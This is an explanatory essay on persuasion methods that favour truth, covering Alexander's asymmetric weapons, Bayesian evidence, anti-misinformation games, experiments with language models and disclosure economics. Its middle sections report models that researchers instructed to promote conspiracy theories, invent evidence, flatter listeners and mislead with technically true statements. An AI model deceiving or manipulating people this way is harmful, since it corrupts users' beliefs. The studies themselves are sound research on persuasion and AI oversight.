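# Persuasion methods that work better for truth than for falsehood

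## What makes a persuasion method favour truth

Some persuasion methods seem to favour whoever is right. A seller who invites the buyer to bring a mechanic risks little if the car is sound, but probably loses the sale if it isn't. Flattery and a confident manner work for anyone, since a seller can use them just as easily when the car is broken. How much a method favours the truth, and when it stops doing so, matters to anyone who has to rely on people who know more than they do.

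The *truth advantage* of a persuasion method is how much more it raises people's belief in a claim when the claim is true than when it is false. If a kind of argument raises listeners' belief by an average of 20 percentage points for true claims and 5 for false ones, its truth advantage is 15 points. A *truth-favouring method* has a positive truth advantage. A *neutral method* works equally well for true and false claims. Repetition, flattery and a confident tone are the usual candidates for neutral methods, because a false claim is as easy to repeat or say firmly as a true one.

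A method that favours neither truth nor falsehood can still be powerful. Flattery, for example, may be very persuasive, but it works equally well for a liar. A method can also favour falsehood. In *Asymmetric Weapons*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, Ravid passes on a warning from the writer Davis Kingsley that some methods do.

### Alexander's asymmetric weapons

The vocabulary of that wiki entry comes from *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), an essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander called a truth-favouring method an "asymmetric weapon" and a neutral one a "symmetric weapon". He was replying to journalists who had concluded that facts no longer persuade anyone. One of them, Tim Harford, had suggested engaging documentaries as a remedy. Alexander objected that the other side can hire film-makers too. A public health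 institute can film a smoker dying of lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man who got cancer from asbestos and was cured by tobacco-funded research. If both films are well made, Alexander expects both to convince, whatever the facts are. Emotional rhetoric worked for both Martin Luther King and Hitler. A side that relies on such methods should win about half the time, and only "by coincidence".

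Alexander made an exception for logical debate. When everyone involved is "charitable and intelligent and wise", the side that is right will have stronger evidence and more experts to cite, though Alexander conceded that these conditions may never occur in real life. The essay also sets a lower bar of five minimum standards for a debate that could possibly be productive. Two people with opposing views must address each other directly. Both must have chosen to be there and hope to get something out of it. Each must respect the other and accept possibly being the mistaken one. There must be no audience keeping score, and they must be able to look up simple facts. They must agree on the question and stick to it. Even then, progress is slow and victories are partial.

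Cognitive psychotherapy was the closest thing to this that Alexander met in his daily work. A patient who is sure that everyone hates her might agree with her therapist to test the belief by writing down what she expects her boyfriend to say, then asking him that night. Over months, such tests can weaken a belief that no single argument could. Unlike a sales technique, they can also show that the patient was right. Very occasionally they do show that people dislike her, and the treatment switches to social skills.

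Opponents can also agree to use such a method, because each believes the facts are on their side and so expects to win. Slate Star Codex describes a case in which two pairs of researchers disagreed over whether correcting people's false beliefs makes them cling to those beliefs harder. They designed a larger study together and each checked the results independently. They found that corrections generally do not backfire.

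The truth advantage depends on the claim and not on the speaker's character, so Alexander's terms "good guys" and "bad guys" are imprecise. A decent person can be wrong about a fact that a scoundrel gets right. Valid logic guarantees a true conclusion only if the premises are true, so Alexander's claim that logic, done right, "can only prove things that are true" also needs qualifying. A speaker who slips in one false premise can derive a false conclusion without any invalid step, so whatever advantage argument gives to truth must come partly from somebody checking the premises.

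### Cheap support and easy exposure

Why should a method favour truth at all? There are two candidate reasons, and they can operate separately.

True claims are easier to support than false ones. If someone bought a camera in Lyon in March, the purchase will have left a receipt, a bank record and a shop assistant's memory. Someone who invents the purchase has to fabricate all of that and keep it consistent with everything else the listener might check. This advantage exists even with a single speaker and no opponent. However, it depends on how hard the evidence is to fake. Once receipts are trivial to forge, a receipt no longer helps the listener distinguish a true story from an invented one.

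False claims are also easier to expose. A false account conflicts with the facts somewhere, and a critic needs to find only one conflict, while the account's defender has to keep all of them from being found. A critic of a true account has to make up a conflict, which the other side can then expose. This works only if the critic has the skill and motive to look for conflicts.

Researchers have proposed *debate* as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, and each earns a reward for winning. The method depends on a truth advantage, because a judge who could not settle the question alone learns something from the winner only if the honest side tends to win.

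In *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (Slate Star Codex, 2019), written two years after the first essay, Alexander raises doubts, mostly about support that is easy to find. Alexander accepts that unlimited intelligence, evidence and time would lead to the truth, but points out that people may not get steadily closer to it along the way. For example, at fifteen Alexander thought the minimum wage obviously helped the poor, since it gave them money. At twenty, after introductory economics, it seemed obvious that it hurt them by destroying jobs. At twenty-five, a couple of studies suggested that the jobs had not vanished after all. By thirty, Alexander knew of a meta-analysis of 64 studies that found no harm and a review of more than 100 that found strong harm, and was "hopelessly confused". If the easy arguments on a question mostly point one way and the difficult ones the other, a diligent student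 will change sides several times, and the study between any two changes may lead away from the truth. Alexander calls a question an "epistemic trap" when more study makes people more wrong, up to a turning point that perhaps nobody has reached yet.

Sometimes the format is too short for the better argument. Alexander favours raising the pay of members of Congress and cabinet secretaries to a million dollars a year. This would cost about two dollars per American, and slightly better decisions on trillion-dollar questions would repay it many times over. That argument takes a paragraph, while the reply that single mothers are starving while politicians ask for more takes one line. Alexander expects the one line to win on Twitter or daytime television. Only 9% of Americans wanted to pay Congress more. In other cases, the person who is right cannot state the reasons at all. Many autistic people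 make repetitive movements, known as stimming, and cannot say why. A psychiatrist can easily argue them into admitting that the habit does them no good, but it does help them, so they avoid the psychiatrist and go on stimming.

The largest example in the essay is British socialism around 1900. By Alexander's account, the best-educated people were the most likely to be socialists, and the strong economic arguments against socialism were still a quarter of a century away. This example is also the weakest evidence, because it works only for readers who already agree that the socialists were wrong, and Alexander tells any communists in the audience to think of another case. None of these stories includes measurements, but they do show that the rule that true claims are easier to support has exceptions, and that the exceptions can cluster. Support is hard to produce when the truth is complicated,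 when its evidence does not exist yet, or when the person who holds it cannot put it into words. In those cases, a method that rewards quick support will favour the false side.

### A worked example

Probability theory gives the size of the tilt. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, then takes one line:

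odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose, using invented figures, that speakers can produce a checkable document for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is 80/20 = 4, so a listener who starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and sees the document moves to 4 to 1, or 80%. If the speaker fails to produce the document, the ratio is 20/80, or one quarter, and belief falls to 20%. Counting gives the same answer. Of 100 claims, half of them true, 50 come with a document, and 40 of those are true. Of the 50 without one, 10 are true.

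The truth advantage follows from the same numbers. Four in five true claims end at 80% belief and the fifth at 20%, so belief in true claims averages 68%. For false claims the shares are reversed, so the average is 32%. Average belief has risen 18 points for true claims and fallen 18 points for false ones, which gives a truth advantage of 36 points.

Suppose the speaker instead just asserts the claim confidently, which speakers can do for 90% of true claims and 90% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the assertion should not change anyone's odds. Real listeners may be moved anyway. If a firm voice takes them from 50% to 70%, it does so for false claims as well as true ones, and they become more certain without getting better at telling the two apart. Conversely, a listener who never looks at the document gains nothing from its ratio of 4. A method's truth advantage therefore depends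 on its audience too, and it takes an experiment to find out whether people move as far as the likelihood ratio implies they should.

Changing the invented figures can make a document, or its absence, much weaker evidence. If forgery improves until 60% of false claims have a convincing document, the ratio drops to 1.33 and a document raises belief only from 50% to 57%. If documents are rare, available for 10% of true claims and 2.5% of false ones, the ratio is still 4, but the absence of a document lowers belief only from 50% to 48%. Alexander's patients are in roughly the second position, because most people cannot give good reasons for most of their harmless habits, so failing to give one is poor evidence that the habit is a mistake.

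### Discernment is not scepticism

An experiment that measures a truth advantage has to test the same method on both true and false claims. A researcher who shows only that vivid stories make people believe true facts about vaccines has learned that vivid stories persuade, but not whether they favour truth. Testing only false claims is also a mistake, and one that is easier to miss. A study that counts only how many fake news stories people reject will give a perfect score to someone who rejects every story. That person has not shown *discernment*, which is the ability to tell true claims from false ones, as distinct from a general tendency to believe or disbelieve claims.

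Research on anti-misinformation games shows how important this can be. In Bad News, which takes about 15 minutes, the player builds a following by spreading fake news with six standard tricks, including impersonation, conspiracy theories and emotional language. Go Viral! is a five-minute version about COVID-19. Both games are based on "inoculation", the idea that a weak dose of manipulation protects people against stronger doses later. In an early study, *Good News about Bad News*, Basol and colleagues (2020) reported that players rated fake headlines as 0.60 standard deviations less reliable after playing. They also collected ratings of three true items but did not report them in the paper.

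*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five published studies with the true items included. It used signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people decide under uncertainty. In this theory, every headline feels true to the reader to some degree. True headlines feel truer on average, but the two groups overlap. The reader calls a headline true if the feeling passes a threshold. Discernment is how far apart the two groups lie. Moving the threshold changes how much the reader accepts overall, but not discernment.

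Simply subtracting belief in fakes from belief in truths does not quite separate the two, as another invented case shows. A trusting reader accepts 98% of true stories and 69% of false ones, a gap of 29 points. The same reader grows suspicious of everything and now accepts 77% and 23%, a gap of 54. On the usual bell-curve version of the theory nothing about the reader's discernment has changed; the threshold has moved to a place where the gap is wider. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham therefore treated each point on the seven-point rating scale as a possible threshold and plotted the share of true items that passed it, the hit rate *H*, against the share of fake items that passed it, the false alarm rate *F*. The area under the resulting curve runs from 0.5, which is guessing, to 1. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen fake, with ties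 counting half. For general scepticism they used a separate index:

B″D = [(1 − *H*)(1 − *F*) − *HF*] / [(1 − *H*)(1 − *F*) + *HF*]

It compares how often a person would reject both a true and a fake item with how often they would accept both. It is positive for sceptical people and negative for trusting people.

In the data from *Good News about Bad News*, the area, which measures discernment, went from 0.73 to 0.75, a change well within chance, while the scepticism index rose from 0.07 to 0.24. In another of the studies, with 58 players, the area stayed at 0.88 and the index rose from −0.16 to 0.14. The largest dataset, 13,564 people who played Bad News online, showed some gain in discernment, from 0.88 to 0.91, but the shift towards scepticism was more than twice as large in standardised terms. Those players had volunteered, there was no control group, and they rated the same five headlines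 before and after. Go Viral! players were better at distinguishing true from false headlines a week after playing, but so was the control group, who had played Tetris.

Other laboratories then collected new data. For *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, four teams repeated the 2020 experiment with more true tweets and also found that players grew more sceptical, with little or no change in discernment. *Re-examining the bad news game*, a preregistered study with Indian participants and headlines, found no significant overall change in discernment or scepticism. An earlier study in India had found that discernment improved, but the improvement did not reappear in this one, which varied which headlines came before the game and which came after.

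The inoculation researchers replied using the same mathematical framework. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, far more data than the 2023 reanalysis had. It found that both games and short videos improved discernment without making people generally more sceptical. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, a newsletter account of the dispute, finds the reply strong but has one reservation, which is that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. Any flaw in their common design would affect all the results, and adding studies would not reduce it.

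Stafford suggests unrealistic headlines as a possible flaw, and the test materials support this concern. In several of the studies that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed, the researchers wrote the fake headlines themselves to illustrate the tricks the game teaches, but took the true ones from real news. A player who learns to spot the tricks will do well on such a test, but might still misjudge a falsehood in sober prose or a true story with an emotional headline. The pooled result probably shows that inoculation can improve discernment on headlines of this type, but the independent studies give reason to doubt that the improvement extends far beyond them.

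Some of the same researchers have since added feedback exercises to the games. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues found that discernment improved when players also did these exercises. This fits the signal-detection account, because a lesson in manipulation gives players reasons to distrust, while feedback can also show them when they have distrusted something true.

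## Whether true claims persuade better in ordinary conversation

In an ordinary conversation, nobody cross-examines the speaker or penalizes lying, and the listener rarely checks the speaker's claims. Real evidence gives an honest speaker little advantage if listeners can't tell it from invented evidence. Language models have made it much easier to study whether true claims persuade better, because a researcher can have the same model argue either side thousands of times, equally fluently, and can allow it to lie.

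### Conspiracy theories, for and against

The most direct test comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned half to chat with a language model that argued for the theory and half with one that argued against it. In three of the experiments, both sets of instructions told the model to build the strongest case it could, argue like a confident expert and invent evidence if that helped. After the chats, which typically took five to ten minutes, participants rated their belief again.

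The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o whose safeguards researchers had trained away. Among its 1,092 participants, belief rose by an average of 13.6 points when the model promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. A separate fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and only 2% true, so the rise measures persuasion towards falsehood and the fall measures persuasion towards truth. The truth advantage was therefore −1.5 points, which is not significantly different from zero (95% confidence interval −4.0 to 1.0). The second experiment, with 814 people, used the ordinary GPT-4o with its safeguards. Belief rose by 11.9 points when the model promoted the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it, again with no significant difference. The safeguards made little difference, since the model argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where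 the researchers asked it to.

Truth did better among people who changed their minds a lot. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Promotion persuaded many people that the theory might be true, while debunking persuaded a smaller number to give it up almost entirely. Truth may have a real advantage in producing large changes of mind, but the scale could explain part of the difference. Participants started at 55 on average, and someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40.

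Participants' impressions of the model didn't protect them either. They rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger (4.11 out of 5, against 3.84 for the debunking model) and said it gave them more new information. They also found it less adversarial, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. Costello and colleagues note that participants chose theories they half believed, so the promoting model could agree with them while the debunking model had to contradict them.

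The false beliefs were easy to reverse. After the promoting chats, the researchers told participants that they had probably heard false claims, and a new model with the full transcript rebutted those claims one by one. In the first experiment this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant in the second experiment was 49% confident that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour, rose to 99% after the chat and fell to 10% after the correction. In the fourth experiment both groups received a correction, which undid the effect of promotion but preserved the effect of debunking, so correction seems to favour truth. However, people misled in everyday life rarely get corrections like these, which came within minutes, addressed everything the first model had said and began with an admission that it might have lied.

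### Persuasion by volume

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) offers a likely explanation for why false theories do so well. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers randomly varied the models' strategy, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or simply following an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

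When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Training a model to choose its most persuasive replies also lowered accuracy, though only by about 2 percentage points in the open models where the training worked best.

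This could mean that lies persuade better, or that a model asked for more facts runs out of accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues favour the second explanation. Telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive, but this is a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Their better evidence is that, among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive.

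The political positions in these experiments were mostly matters of policy, with no true or false answer, so the results don't show whether true claims persuade better. They do suggest why conversation might favor neither truth nor falsehood. If listeners respond to the number of apparent facts and can't check them during the chat, an invented fact persuades as well as a real one. A speaker who is free to invent facts can support a false claim about as easily as a true one. Such facts persuade listeners even though they shouldn't, since their likelihood ratio is close to 1.

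### Telling the persuader to be accurate

In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. This simple instruction raised the truth advantage from roughly zero to 6.4 points among the 818 participants. Promotion now raised belief by only 4.6 points, while debunking lowered it by 11.0, almost as much as before. However, anyone who wanted to mislead people could leave the instruction out.

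Part of the change came from conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory as instructed. This happened in 14.8% of the promoting conversations, and the model often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out accurate facts. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations, so it must have risen by about 7.8 points in the rest to give the overall average of 4.6. If every conversation had followed the instructions, the average rise would have dropped from 11.9 points to about 7.8 instead of 4.6. By this rough estimate, the refusals explain a little under half of the drop, although Costello and colleagues attribute the larger share to them.

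To make the comparison fair, the researchers also left out debunking conversations about theories that the model would have refused to promote. Debunking then beat promotion by 3.1 points, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero. They hadn't registered this analysis in advance, so the advantage for theories the model would promote is less certain than the overall one.

The persuasion that remained relied largely on true statements. With the accuracy instruction, 5.9% of the promoting model's claims were clearly false, compared with 22.8% without it. The model seems to have turned to *paltering*, which means misleading someone with statements that are each true. For instance, a model could truthfully say that governments have run secret weather experiments and that the trails behind aircraft can last for hours, and leave the listener to infer that the two are connected. Paltering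 is a problem for any method that checks claims one at a time.

Even the models that were allowed to lie didn't depend much on lying. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, promotion still raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. The equivalent figure in the third was only 5.1, so accuracy alone probably doesn't explain why the instruction weakened promotion. A model that has to weigh accuracy against persuasion may also argue more cautiously and add more qualifications.

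The fourth experiment used four of the most advanced models at the time, all permitted to invent evidence. Three of them were more persuasive than GPT-4o in both directions. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points and lowered it by 17.1, Grok 4 raised it by 20.9 and lowered it by 18.5, and Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16.1 and lowered it by 25.3. Averaged over the three, promotion and debunking each moved people by about 20 points, so these more persuasive models showed no advantage for truth. Claude raised belief the most, even though about 41% of its claims in favour of the theories were false, compared with 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini.

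The fourth model, GPT-5.2, argued against the theories in 62.5% of the conversations where it was instructed to argue for them, and belief fell by 14.0 points as a result. For someone talking to GPT-5.2, this is a large truth advantage. But it comes from the model's refusal to argue one side, not from the listener's judgement, so it lasts only as long as the developer maintains that refusal and applies only to questions where the model has the facts right.

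### What people would post

Costello's team found a clearer advantage for truth in what people were willing to say in public. Before and after the chat in the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share of participants who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Promotion had much less effect. Claude and Grok each increased the share who would post in favour by just under 9 points, which was not quite statistically significant, and Gemini's increase of 4 points was well within the range expected by chance. Fewer people would post in favour after talking to GPT-5.2, because it had mostly argued against the theories.

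Changes in belief can't explain this gap, because promotion and debunking moved belief by similar amounts in the conversations where the models did as instructed. The gap was just as large among people whose belief had not moved in the model's direction. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are careful about sharing something that might be false because doing so could damage their reputation. If so, a false belief may spread less from person to person than a true one, even when a persuader can convince people of both equally well.

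The posts were hypothetical, since having people publish conspiracy theories would have been unethical. The choice of topic may be a bigger limitation, because with conspiracy theories the false side is usually also the embarrassing one, and the experiment can't separate the effect of falsehood from that of embarrassment. Someone who had just learned that a disreputable-sounding theory was true might be equally reluctant to post about it.

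### Paying people to persuade and to be right

Conspiracy theories are an unusual subject, and the participants lost nothing by being wrong. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used quiz questions instead. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers to ten two-option questions, including trivia and forecasts. For each question, a persuader argued for either the right answer or the wrong one, chosen at random. Some quiz takers chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and others chatted with people who earned money each time they persuaded a quiz taker. A control group answered alone.

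Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 89% of the time when it was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For human persuaders, the figures were 85% and 35%. But there would have been a 40-point gap without any persuasion, because people working alone chose the right answer 70% of the time and the wrong one 30% of the time.

The comparison with the control group is more informative. Truthful persuasion by Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points, and deceptive persuasion lowered it by 15.1. For human persuaders, both changes were 7.8 points. Measured in points, humans were equally effective in both directions, and Claude was slightly better at misleading. However, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, someone who starts at 70% can improve by only 30 points but can get worse by 70.

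Comparing odds allows for this. The control group's odds of a right answer were about 2.4 to 1. Claude roughly doubled them, to 4.7 to 1, when it argued for the truth, and roughly halved them, to 1.2 to 1, when it argued against it. Human persuaders raised the odds by a factor of 1.5 when they argued for the truth and lowered them by a factor of 1.4 when they argued against it. By this measure, Claude and the human persuaders were each about as effective for falsehood as for truth. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, on a somewhat different set of questions, deception had a slightly larger effect. Truthful persuasion raised the odds by a factor of about 1.7, and deceptive persuasion lowered them by a factor of about 2.2.

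An advantage for true claims did develop over the course of the quiz. Claude's success rate when arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while its success rate for right answers showed no clear decline. Quiz takers who had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it agreed with Claude less often afterwards. They seem to have noticed that it was unreliable. Human persuaders showed no such decline, but they had less influence to begin with.

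In an exploratory analysis of the chats, the researchers looked for the source of Claude's lead over human persuaders. Claude's messages were about five times as long as the humans' and contained more words expressing complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely". Of the features the researchers tested together, only the certainty words helped explain the lead.

### What the listener already knows

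Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found a truth advantage, but only under certain conditions. In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were tricky, and participants got only about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, and could change their answers. The adviser was told to argue for an assigned answer and was allowed to lie.

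The first two experiments tested for a truth advantage on the fifth question, which was always one the participant felt unsure about. In the first experiment, the model persuaded participants 76% of the time when it argued for the true answer and 82% when it argued for the false one, a difference well within chance. The second experiment also found no truth advantage on this question. But the model did better with the truth on the first question of each session, which participants had answered confidently. Across both experiments, it persuaded 84% of the people who disagreed with it on that first question when it was right and 57% when it was wrong.

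Jones's team then pooled 677 such disagreements from all four experiments, using only conversations in which the truth of the adviser's claim was independent of its past record. The truth advantage was about 1 percentage point when people were 50% confident in their original answer and about 17 points when they were 90% confident. Nearly all of the difference came from people who had originally been right. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the model's chance of talking them out of the right answer fell from 82% to 60%. For people who had been wrong, its chance of talking them into the right answer fell only from 83% to 77%.

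Stubbornness alone doesn't explain this, because it would lead confident people to keep wrong answers as well as right ones. Confidence doesn't show that someone is right either, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Confident people's reasons probably held up better in discussion when their answers were right.

Models also conceded in 8% of the conversations where they had to defend a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 where they defended a true one. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half of its day-ten size. The answer is day nine, and models told to argue for day five conceded in 54% of the conversations. These concessions don't explain the effect of confidence, which became slightly stronger when the researchers left them out.

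True claims also seem to persuade better than false ones only when people discuss them. The third experiment replaced the conversation for some participants with a one-line hint that named an answer as correct but gave no reasons they could test. Among people who got no feedback, true hints changed 25% of minds on the first four questions, and false hints changed 32%. In full conversations, the figures were 81% for true answers and 48% for false ones.

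The fourth experiment added human advisers, who had to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned them. On the last question, they succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. The AI adviser, GPT-5, succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones, a gap that just missed statistical significance (p = .06). The gap was larger for humans (32 points) than for the AI (15 points), but this difference was not significant (p = .27), so the data don't establish that AI persuaders have a smaller truth advantage than people.

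Human advisers succeeded only 26% of the time when they had answered a question correctly but had to argue for a false answer. Disbelief alone doesn't seem to explain their difficulty, because advisers who had answered incorrectly but had to argue for the true answer had the highest success rate, 74%. It is harder to tell what helped the AI advisers. The true answer was usually also the one the model would have given if asked neutrally, so its advantage may have come from the model arguing for its own view.

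### Learning that an adviser is unreliable

People who can't tell that a particular claim is false might still notice over time that an adviser is often wrong. Jones and colleagues tested this by making some advisers right on all of the first four questions and others wrong on all four. In the third experiment, the last question was always one on which the participant was confident and correct, and the adviser always argued for the false answer.

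Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. They gave up their own correct answer 67% of the time to an adviser that had always been right before, and 21% of the time to one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the rates were 38% for the previously accurate adviser and 48% for the previously inaccurate one, a difference that could be due to chance, so four wrong answers in a row did not make an adviser detectably less persuasive. Feedback protected people from the inaccurate adviser, but a good record also helped an adviser mislead them, a problem that any system of track records has to address.

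Participants who received no feedback had often resisted the inaccurate adviser's false claims on the earlier questions, but this didn't make them more wary of the adviser. They may have been sure enough to keep their answers but not sure enough to decide that the adviser was unreliable. In the quiz experiment, by contrast, participants who held firm against Claude did tend to comply less later. The quiz had ten questions instead of five, and its participants did much better on their own, so they may have had more chances to notice the model's errors.

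Even with feedback, an adviser that had just been wrong four times persuaded 61% of participants on the last question of the first experiment, which was one they felt unsure about. Participants rated that adviser about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead. Trust in the AI advisers mostly started high and fell when feedback exposed mistakes, so a new adviser had little need to earn it.

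A careful listener could have used clues in the conversations to judge whether an AI adviser was arguing for a true answer. The researchers had another model label 3,563 conversations for features such as flattery, analogies and false statements. Advisers used mathematics and scientific principles more often when they argued for true answers, which fits the idea that truth is easier to support. They made false statements in 94% of the conversations where they argued for a false answer and 7% of those where they argued for a true one. But flattery was the best predictor of persuasion. The odds of persuading the participant were about 2.5 times as high when the adviser's first message contained flattery, after allowing for how the participant had opened the conversation. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may partly be a response to people who already seemed open to persuasion.

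Participants who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but those who rated themselves more knowledgeable about the subject were not. Being harder to persuade is not the same as being better at telling true claims from false ones.

### Why the studies disagree

Prior confidence probably explains most of the disagreement, but the two main sets of experiments measured it differently. On the conspiracy scale, 50 means complete uncertainty, and participants had to start between 25 and 75. In the experiments on reasoning questions, 0% confidence meant a pure guess and 100% meant certainty. A person at 75 on the first scale is halfway between uncertainty and certainty, or about 50% confident on the second. So nearly everyone in the conspiracy experiments was in the range where Jones and colleagues found a truth advantage of only about one point, and it isn't surprising that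 those experiments found none. Because people mostly seek advice about things they aren't sure of, these results give little reason to expect truth to win on its own.

The topic also matters, though the evidence for this is thinner. A listener can check a claim about a doubling sourdough starter by working backwards from day ten. A claim about a secret government programme depends on documents and witnesses the listener can't consult during the conversation, so the speaker can invent them. But even on reasoning questions, the truth advantage disappeared when people were unsure of their answers. Listeners can't check an answer by reasoning if they have no idea how to start.

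Studies also differ in how freely they let persuaders invent evidence and in what they mean by "false". PsyPost's *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation* describes four experiments in which people wrote messages using either information they believed to be true or information they believed to be false. In two of the experiments, GPT-3.5, an older model, wrote the messages instead. Readers found the truthful messages more persuasive and more interesting, and changed their beliefs more in response to them. The false messages often made readers believe the claim less.

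Those writers had to use false information. A persuader who only has to defend a false conclusion can use any true facts that seem to support it, and about three quarters of the claims that GPT-4o made for conspiracy theories were not clearly false. The use of true facts can't be the whole explanation, because Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 16 to 21 points with claims that were mostly false. Both models are far more capable than GPT-3.5 and probably better than most volunteers at making an invention sound plausible, so true claims may have had an advantage partly because those earlier writers were bad at lying.

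## Evidence the listener can check

The listeners in most of those experiments had no way to check what the speaker told them. Under *verifiable disclosure*, they can check all of it, so the speaker can withhold evidence but not fake it. For example, any decent set of scales will expose a dealer who lies about a diamond's weight. The speaker can still try to mislead people by keeping quiet about whatever is unfavourable, but two economics papers from 1981 argued that this shouldn't work either.

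### Why silence gives a seller away

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) chose to study a monopolist selling an unfamiliar product to buyers it will never deal with again, because such a seller has the most to gain from misleading people. In his example, the monopolist sells closed boxes that could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can state it exactly, state a minimum or say nothing, but any statement has to be true. A seller who says "at least six" must have exactly six, because with seven they could have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a seller who says nothing has an empty box.

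Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of seller, one for each level of quality from 1 to 10. Each seller can prove the quality of their goods for free, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. At first, buyers assume that a seller who offers no proof has goods of average quality.

| Sellers still silent | What buyers pay a silent seller | Who would earn more by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
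| 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 6 to 10 |
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | nobody |

Economists call this process unravelling. Whenever the better sellers leave the silent group, its average quality falls, so the best of those who remain have a reason to leave too. In the end only the worst seller has nothing to gain by speaking, so buyers can identify the worst goods from silence as reliably as from an inspection report. The table lays out this reasoning in rounds, but Grossman's buyers work it all out in advance and assume the worst quality consistent with what the seller has told them. The sellers know this, so they disclose everything at the start.

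Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but not misreport them. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to reveal everything relevant. Milgrom had to exclude another possible outcome, in which the buyer ignores whatever the salesman reports, so the salesman has no reason to report anything useful. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, but Milgrom thought this outcome unreasonable because a buyer with precise evidence would surely use it.

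If listeners reason like this, checkable evidence favors truth as much as any method could, because they end up believing exactly what is true. Speakers don't need to be honest by temperament or face an opponent. A law against fraud would be enough, and also requiring sellers to disclose information would add little.

Grossman said the evidence has to be easy to communicate as well as easy to check. A patient might need four years of medical school to understand a doctor's contribution to the study of ulcers. The doctor could more quickly say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", but nobody could easily verify it. A guarantee can sometimes replace the missing evidence. A car maker can't easily prove that a car is well built, but it can offer a warranty against breakdowns, because anyone can see whether the car breaks down. In Grossman's model, buyers treat anything less than a full warranty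 as a warning about quality.

### Speakers who may have nothing to show

Unravelling also depends on buyers knowing that a silent seller has something to disclose. Milgrom noted that the model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and suggested dropping this assumption by making the amount of data random. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied this problem for company managers, who often withhold information such as earnings forecasts even when releasing it would move the share price without affecting the company's future earnings. One of Dye's explanations is that investors can't distinguish a manager who is hiding a bad forecast from one who has none.

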